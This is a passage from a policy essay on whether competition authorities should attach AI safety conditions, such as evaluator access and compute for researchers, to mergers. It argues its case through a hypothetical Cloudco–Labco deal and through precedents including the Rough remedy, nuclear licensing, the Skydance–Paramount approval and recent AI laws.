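That lack of complaints would be weak evidence by itself, because Live Nation's venues also mostly did not complain for years. But Ofgem did not have to wait for a complaint. It could check storage and trading figures against the rules, and its other powers over Centrica gave the company good reason to stay on friendly terms. The market also changed slowly. When the ageing facility became less predictable, the CMA changed the terms in 2016 so that Ofgem could adjust the capacity Centrica had to offer.

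### Which AI safety conditions would a company obey?

The cases differ on four features also identified in the studies: whether anyone can measure the duty, whether it conflicts with the company's interest, how fast the market changes, and whether an outsider will notice a breach and report it. The Rough remedy did well on all four, although its firewall required Centrica to give up a profitable advantage. The Live Nation terms did badly on the first two, and venues were less likely to report breaches because they feared losing concerts.

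The company's own incentives are the biggest problem for AI safety terms. Frontier Economics' *Merger Remedies Review* (2025), a submission to the CMA from a consultancy that advises merging companies, argues that a promise to invest works best when it locks in something the company already wants to do. Such a promise is least credible when the merger has weakened the company's reason to invest. But under the competition test, an authority can usually justify a safety term only by finding that the merger would make the company less willing to spend on safety. That finding also suggests that the company will try to get round the term.

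The table ranks the three kinds of AI safety condition by how likely Cloudco would be to comply. The ranking is inferred from other industries, because no competition authority is known to have tried any of the three.

| | Compute for researchers | Evaluator access | Safety commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure it? | Yes, in chip-hours | Mostly, though "full access" invites argument | Only whether a test took place |
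| Does it run against Cloudco's interest? | It is a cost, and a bigger one when chips are scarce | Yes, if a bad report could delay a release | Yes, whenever a test could delay a release |
| How badly would rapid change hurt it? | Somewhat, though a percentage of the fleet adjusts itself | Somewhat, because the access list needs updating | Badly, because tests go out of date |
| Who would complain? | Researchers who are short of hours | The evaluator | Perhaps a member of staff |
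| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Compute for researchers ranks first because it most resembles the capacity at Rough. It would rank lower if the compute went to rival labs. Those labs would complain loudly, but Cloudco would be helping companies that take its customers, much as T-Mobile had to help Dish.

However, obeying a condition does not necessarily make a company safer. Cloudco could deliver every chip-hour and still release a dangerous model. Evaluator access does more to reveal danger in Labco's own models, so it may be more useful even if Cloudco is somewhat more likely to resist it.

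An authority could also improve its chances of getting compliance by relying less on complaints. Evaluators and researchers may hesitate to complain about a company they depend on, as Live Nation's venues did. The FTC found the same reluctance among companies that had bought divested businesses, and a 2011 study by Canada's Competition Bureau found that companies avoided arbitration to protect their business relationships. Ofgem's method suggests a partial solution, which is to send records of tests, access and incidents straight to the authority so that it can spot breaches itself.

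A named outsider with technical knowledge also helps. When Arqiva, which transmits television and radio signals, merged with its main competitor in 2007, it had to pay for an independent adjudicator. By the time of the CMA's evaluation, nobody had brought a formal dispute, because the adjudicator usually settled problems informally. However, the adjudicator had no explicit right to audit how Arqiva protected confidential information and needed the company's agreement to do so. The written access list in the draft order is meant to prevent the same problem for Labco's evaluator.

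The British record is also discouraging for the idea that the CMA could ask ministers to give AISI legal powers after the merger. The CMA has evaluated two merger remedies that included a recommendation to government, one about incubators for newborn babies and the other about clinical waste, and judged both recommendations ineffective.

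## Should competition authorities take on AI safety?

Conduct remedies have a mixed record, which is one reason to hesitate before giving competition officials another kind to police. Many competition lawyers worry more broadly about mission creep, an authority's gradual move into aims that its statute did not give it. The term covers several objections, some much stronger than others.

### Lack of expertise, and a lesson from nuclear power

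Competition officials are mostly lawyers and economists. They can estimate how many of Labco's customers would switch to Cloudco, but they can't judge the quality of a test that checks whether an AI model helps people make biological weapons. Supporters of safety conditions reply that an authority can get the expertise it lacks from others. For 35 years, the United States did the reverse and required its nuclear safety regulator to protect competition between electricity companies.

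The reasons go back to 1954, when Congress opened nuclear power to private business. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Kansas Gas and Electric Company, et al. (Wolf Creek Generating Station)* (1999), legislators wanted everyone to share the benefits of a technology that taxpayers had largely paid for. But only the biggest electricity companies could afford a reactor, and they might shut out the small ones. Letting a small company buy part of a plant would not help if a big company owned the power lines and refused to carry the small company's electricity.

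The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-560* (1970) set out how the review would work:

1. A company applied for a permit to build a plant, and the regulator sent the application to the Attorney General.
2. The Attorney General had up to 180 days to give advice on competition.
3. The regulator decided whether the plant would "create or maintain a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws". It did not need to find that anyone had broken them.
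4. If the answer was yes, it could refuse the licence or attach conditions.

About a quarter of operating licences ended up with antitrust conditions, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Standard Review Plan on Transfer and Amendment of Antitrust License Conditions*. Many required the owner to carry other companies' electricity. The commission enforced the conditions. In May 1980 it issued a notice of violation to Mississippi Power & Light over transmission, wholesale power and shares in the Grand Gulf plant. The commission's staff later reported that the company appeared to have reversed its policies. One firm that filed a brief in the 1999 case claimed that the conditions had saved small utilities millions of dollars without delaying any licences, but this claim was advocacy rather than the result of a study.

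The scheme ended because it duplicated other agencies' powers, not because the nuclear regulator lacked expertise, which the Justice Department supplied. From 1976 companies had to notify the antitrust agencies of large deals, and a 1992 law let the federal energy regulator order companies to carry each other's power. In 1999 the nuclear regulator stopped its antitrust reviews of licence transfers, calling them "not a sensible use of our limited resources" when it needed those resources for radiation safety. Congress abolished the review for new licences in 2005 but left the old conditions in force. Some now make little sense because they require companies that own no power lines to carry electricity.

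On this evidence, an authority can work outside its field if an expert body has a legal duty to answer its questions, as the Attorney General did. No American AI body has a similar duty to advise the FTC, and Britain's AISI has none to advise the CMA. The nuclear case also suggests that an authority should stop doing work outside its field once a better-placed regulator can do it.

### Who gave them a mandate?

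Deciding how much safety to require means weighing it against other goals. Vickers (2024), in *Should Competition Monopolise Merger Policy?*, argues that unelected competition officials should not make such choices. He ran the Office of Fair Trading, at first under an older law that judged mergers by the public interest. That law covered matters as different as prices and the regional spread of jobs, so ministers had the final say and answered to Parliament. When Britain narrowed the test to competition in 2003, it gave the decisions to independent officials and let a specialist tribunal review them. He thinks the narrow test justifies their independence.

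Ministers can also get the balance wrong. They cleared Lloyds TSB's purchase of HBOS in 2008 to protect financial stability, but HBOS's losses weakened Lloyds. In 2009 the government had to rescue the combined bank and take a 43% stake.

Many safety conditions don't trade competition for safety, which is the best answer to Vickers. If Cloudco sells its own model business and also keeps Labco's evaluator, customers don't lose competition for the sake of the evaluator. Vickers himself thinks it might be feasible to give a separate regulator an extra veto over mergers, and sees the difficulty in trading one aim against another.

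That answer is good enough for a modest clause that is well justified on competition grounds. It fails once officials have to decide how dangerous a model may be before Cloudco must withhold it, because that is a question for a legislature. American courts would probably agree. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress for agency decisions of major importance, and since 2024 judges have not deferred to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. If the FTC read "competition" to include catastrophic risk, the courts would give that reading little support.

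### Rules for one company and not its rivals

A merger condition binds only the company that merges. In 2007, the FTC gave this as a reason for refusing to impose privacy conditions. The limit matters because other companies can offset the condition's effect. In climate policy, for example, the EU caps total emissions from certain industries and lets companies trade permits. Vickers points out that if a merger leads one of these companies to pollute less, it can sell its spare permits to others, and total emissions stay the same. Similarly, customers who don't want to wait for Labco's evaluator could take a dangerous request to another lab.

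But Labco already waits for its evaluator, so a clause that preserves this arrangement leaves it no worse placed against its rivals than before the merger. The objection is stronger against new burdens that rivals would not have to match, such as giving researchers 2% of Cloudco's compute. Preserving what a lab already does is also unfair in one respect, because the order would be strictest on the labs that had volunteered the most. A fixed end date reduces this unfairness but does not remove it.

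### Consent under pressure

Companies in a hurry will sign things that no court would impose. Suppose an in-depth investigation would delay Cloudco's $80 billion purchase by six months, and Cloudco reckons the cost of delay at 5% a year. Avoiding the investigation is then worth

$80 billion × 0.05 × 0.5 = $2 billion.

Cloudco would rationally accept any clause that cost less than this, even if the authority had no legal basis for it. Once it had accepted, it would have no reason to challenge the clause in court.

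Cloudco has excellent lawyers and can always refuse a negotiated term. In the United States, the agency would then have to persuade a judge to stop the deal. Refusal is a real option for a company with time and a strong case, but it doesn't protect the public's interest in officials staying within the law when a company is willing to accept the term. An authority should therefore publish the harm that each term addresses, let outsiders challenge whether the term addresses that harm, and drop any term for which it can't name one.

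### Approval in return for weak promises

The opposite danger is that Cloudco gets the better of the bargain. Vickers raised this concern about Vodafone and Three before the CMA cleared their merger. If the companies would have made the promised investment anyway, the promise was worth nothing to customers; otherwise, the CMA was accepting less competition in exchange for investment. He also warned that a company might hold back spending before a merger so that it had more to offer during one, as Comcast did with its cheap broadband.

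A promise to do what a company already intends to do can still be useful, because its intentions may change. Cloudco may sincerely intend to keep Labco's evaluator, then change its mind two years later when a rival releases a better model. An enforceable clause would still require Cloudco to keep the evaluator.

The sensible safeguard is to add safety terms to competition remedies, never to substitute them. Before accepting a safety term, officials could ask whether they would clear the deal without it. If they wouldn't, and the term does not itself restore competition, they would be letting Cloudco gain market power in exchange for a safety promise.

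### News bias as a merger term: Skydance and Paramount

Future officeholders will inherit the power to set merger conditions and may have a very different idea of the public good. In 2025 the film company Skydance needed the FCC's approval to buy Paramount, which owned the CBS television network. The FCC was already investigating a complaint about CBS's editing of a *60 Minutes* interview with Kamala Harris. Donald Trump had sued over the same interview, and Paramount paid $16 million to settle, according to Fortune (2025).

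Two days before the approval, Skydance put its promises in writing. The FCC's *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of Paramount Global* (2025) lists them:

- CBS's reporting would be "fair, unbiased, and fact-based", and the company's programmes would reflect views from across the political spectrum.
- An ombudsman would examine complaints of bias for at least two years and report to the company's president.
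- The company would have no diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, and would end those at Paramount.

The FCC found that the merger would do no material harm, so the promises were not repairing any damage from it. The FCC counted them among the merger's benefits instead. It described its approval as "not conditional" in a footnote but made it "subject to the commitments" in the conclusion. In the same order, it told trade unions that the First Amendment prevented it from requiring a minimum amount of union-made programming. The difference seems to be that Skydance had volunteered its terms on content but not the terms the unions wanted.

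Commissioner Gomez dissented (*Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2025). She accused the FCC of pressing Paramount into the private settlement, meddling in employment matters that belonged to other agencies and imposing "never-before-seen controls over newsroom decisions". In its order, the FCC treats the lawsuit as unrelated to its review.

The ombudsman has had little visible effect. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *CBS News hired an independent watchdog. What's he doing?* (2026) reports that Kenneth Weinstein, a former think-tank executive with no experience of overseeing news, had made no public statement in nine months. He had told some employees that he was scheduled to work one day a month. When CBS fired three *60 Minutes* correspondents who had complained of political interference, an interviewer asked the FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, whether Weinstein should investigate. Carr replied,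 "I don't think so." Paramount said Weinstein had independently assessed the concerns that reached him and raised them with executives when appropriate.

Regulators could easily do the same to an AI company. The day before the FCC's decision, Trump had ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". An official who thought Labco's chatbot leaned left could call this a safety problem and make Cloudco appoint somebody to correct it.

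Supporters of safety conditions could fairly argue that refusing them would not prevent such abuse. The FCC wrote the Skydance terms, and the FTC wrote its terms for Omnicom, without an AI precedent. The American Action Forum's *The FTC’s DEI for Conservatives* describes the Omnicom order as early confirmation that the administration would use antitrust against perceived bias. But officials reuse old conditions for new purposes. The FCC supported the CBS ombudsman requirement by citing its 2011 order on Comcast and NBCUniversal, which had used a similar device against editorial bias. A safety condition that specified the danger, the test and the end date would be harder to reuse than a general duty to be responsible.

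### The Supreme Court and the FTC's independence

Congress designed the FTC to resist political pressure. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In March 2025 Trump nevertheless fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them their service did not fit his administration's priorities.

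Slaughter sued, but the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss the officials who use it. The Court regarded the FTC's writing of binding rules, suing of companies and deciding of cases in-house as executive acts, and it overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

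The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The Federal Reserve is an exception under a separate ruling from the same day. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* says the FTC is now as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is.

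The ruling does not change the Clayton Act, so the FTC still needs a competition case before it can ask for a remedy. The ruling does change who can decide what goes into a settlement. A president who wanted a safety clause could insist on one, and Cloudco could ask the White House to remove it. A five-year order would outlast the president's term, and the next president could dismiss commissioners who insisted on enforcing it.

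The decision partly answers the complaint about the lack of a democratic mandate, since voters choose the president who now controls the FTC, but that control also makes political misuse more likely. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, suggested that Congress might never have given such agencies so much power if they had not been independent. If Congress considered adding AI safety to the FTC's duties, it would have to decide whether to grant that power without the independence. As one safeguard, the Congressional Research Service suggests requiring more than a simple majority for a commission to act, which could give members of the minority party a say if the president had appointed any.

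Other countries' authorities face political pressure too. In January 2025 British ministers replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's UK business because they wanted the authority to do more for economic growth.

### What would a condition add to existing law?

Governments now have other ways to make a lab test its models, most of which don't depend on a merger. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026. A code of practice explains how to comply. Developers that sign it are expected to get outside evaluation of models that pose systemic risk, with exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified evaluator. But signing is voluntary, and Meta refused.

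California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but they can comply by saying that none did. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

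SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so a takeover by Cloudco could bring a small lab under the law's full set of duties for the first time, even if the merger were approved without safety conditions.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Congress could override both state laws, but a federal consent order would not depend on them.

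The FTC can also act under its consumer-protection powers, which cover unfair or deceptive practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios reported later that month that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. If a lab misled customers about its safeguards, a settlement could impose extensive requirements. The FTC's 2019 privacy order against Facebook came with a $5 billion penalty and regular checks by an outside assessor for 20 years. A similar order against an AI lab could require independent testing, and the FTC wouldn't need a merger or a theory of harm to competition. Such an order would be harder to obtain against a lab that had made no promises to its customers.

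| Subject | Law in force by January 2027 | What a merger condition could add |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required in California and New York; the EU requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks | A ban on weakening it |
| Incident reports | Required in all three | Very little |
| Evaluator access before release | Voluntary, apart from the Commission's power to appoint its own experts | Access that the company cannot withdraw |
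| Staff who talk to evaluators | SB 53 protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company | Protection for talking to an outside evaluator |
| Compute for researchers | California has a plan for a public computing cluster | A fixed number of chip-hours |

Evaluator access is the biggest gap in the law, and it is also the safety condition a competition authority could most easily justify. Requiring Labco to publish a framework or report incidents would mostly repeat what the law already requires.

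### Three ways to fill the gaps

A general statute could require every frontier lab to admit an evaluator before each major release. It would cover companies that never merge and those that use acquihires and compute contracts to avoid merger review. It would also meet the objections about mandate and unequal treatment. In a U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection of antitrust experts' views, one expert preferred this kind of advance regulation to any change in antitrust law. But such a statute would be hard to pass. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year.

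A public-interest ground for AI mergers would be narrower and could be quicker, at least in Britain, where ministers can add one by order. But ministers could also use it to allow a harmful merger, as in the Lloyds case, and a loosely worded ground would make terms like Skydance's more likely. Parliament could reduce both risks by letting ministers use the ground to impose extra conditions but never to excuse a loss of competition. That limit would require amending the Enterprise Act itself, which would remove much of the advantage in speed.

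Legislators could instead require the competition authority to refer AI mergers to a safety body, much as the nuclear regulator had to consult the Attorney General. In Britain it might work like this:

1. The CMA notifies AISI of any merger involving a company that trains frontier models.
2. AISI has 30 working days to report which safety arrangements the merger puts at risk.
3. AISI sets conditions to protect those arrangements, and the companies can appeal to a tribunal.
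4. The CMA decides the competition case separately, and neither body can trade its own concerns for the other's.
5. AISI enforces its conditions until they expire or a general law replaces them.

Britain already runs a separate security review alongside the CMA's. Vickers reports that in that system's first full year, companies sent in 866 notifications, and the government called in 65 for closer review and imposed final orders on 15. Far fewer deals involve frontier labs, so AISI could probably cope with the number of cases.

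The third step is essential and needs legislation. If AISI could only advise, the CMA could act on its report only if it found a competition reason to do so. For evaluator access, a general statute would still be better, because a lab's models can be just as dangerous when no one is buying the lab. A referral would usefully supplement the statute by covering things a general law could easily miss, such as a new owner's plan to merge two safety teams and dismiss half the staff.
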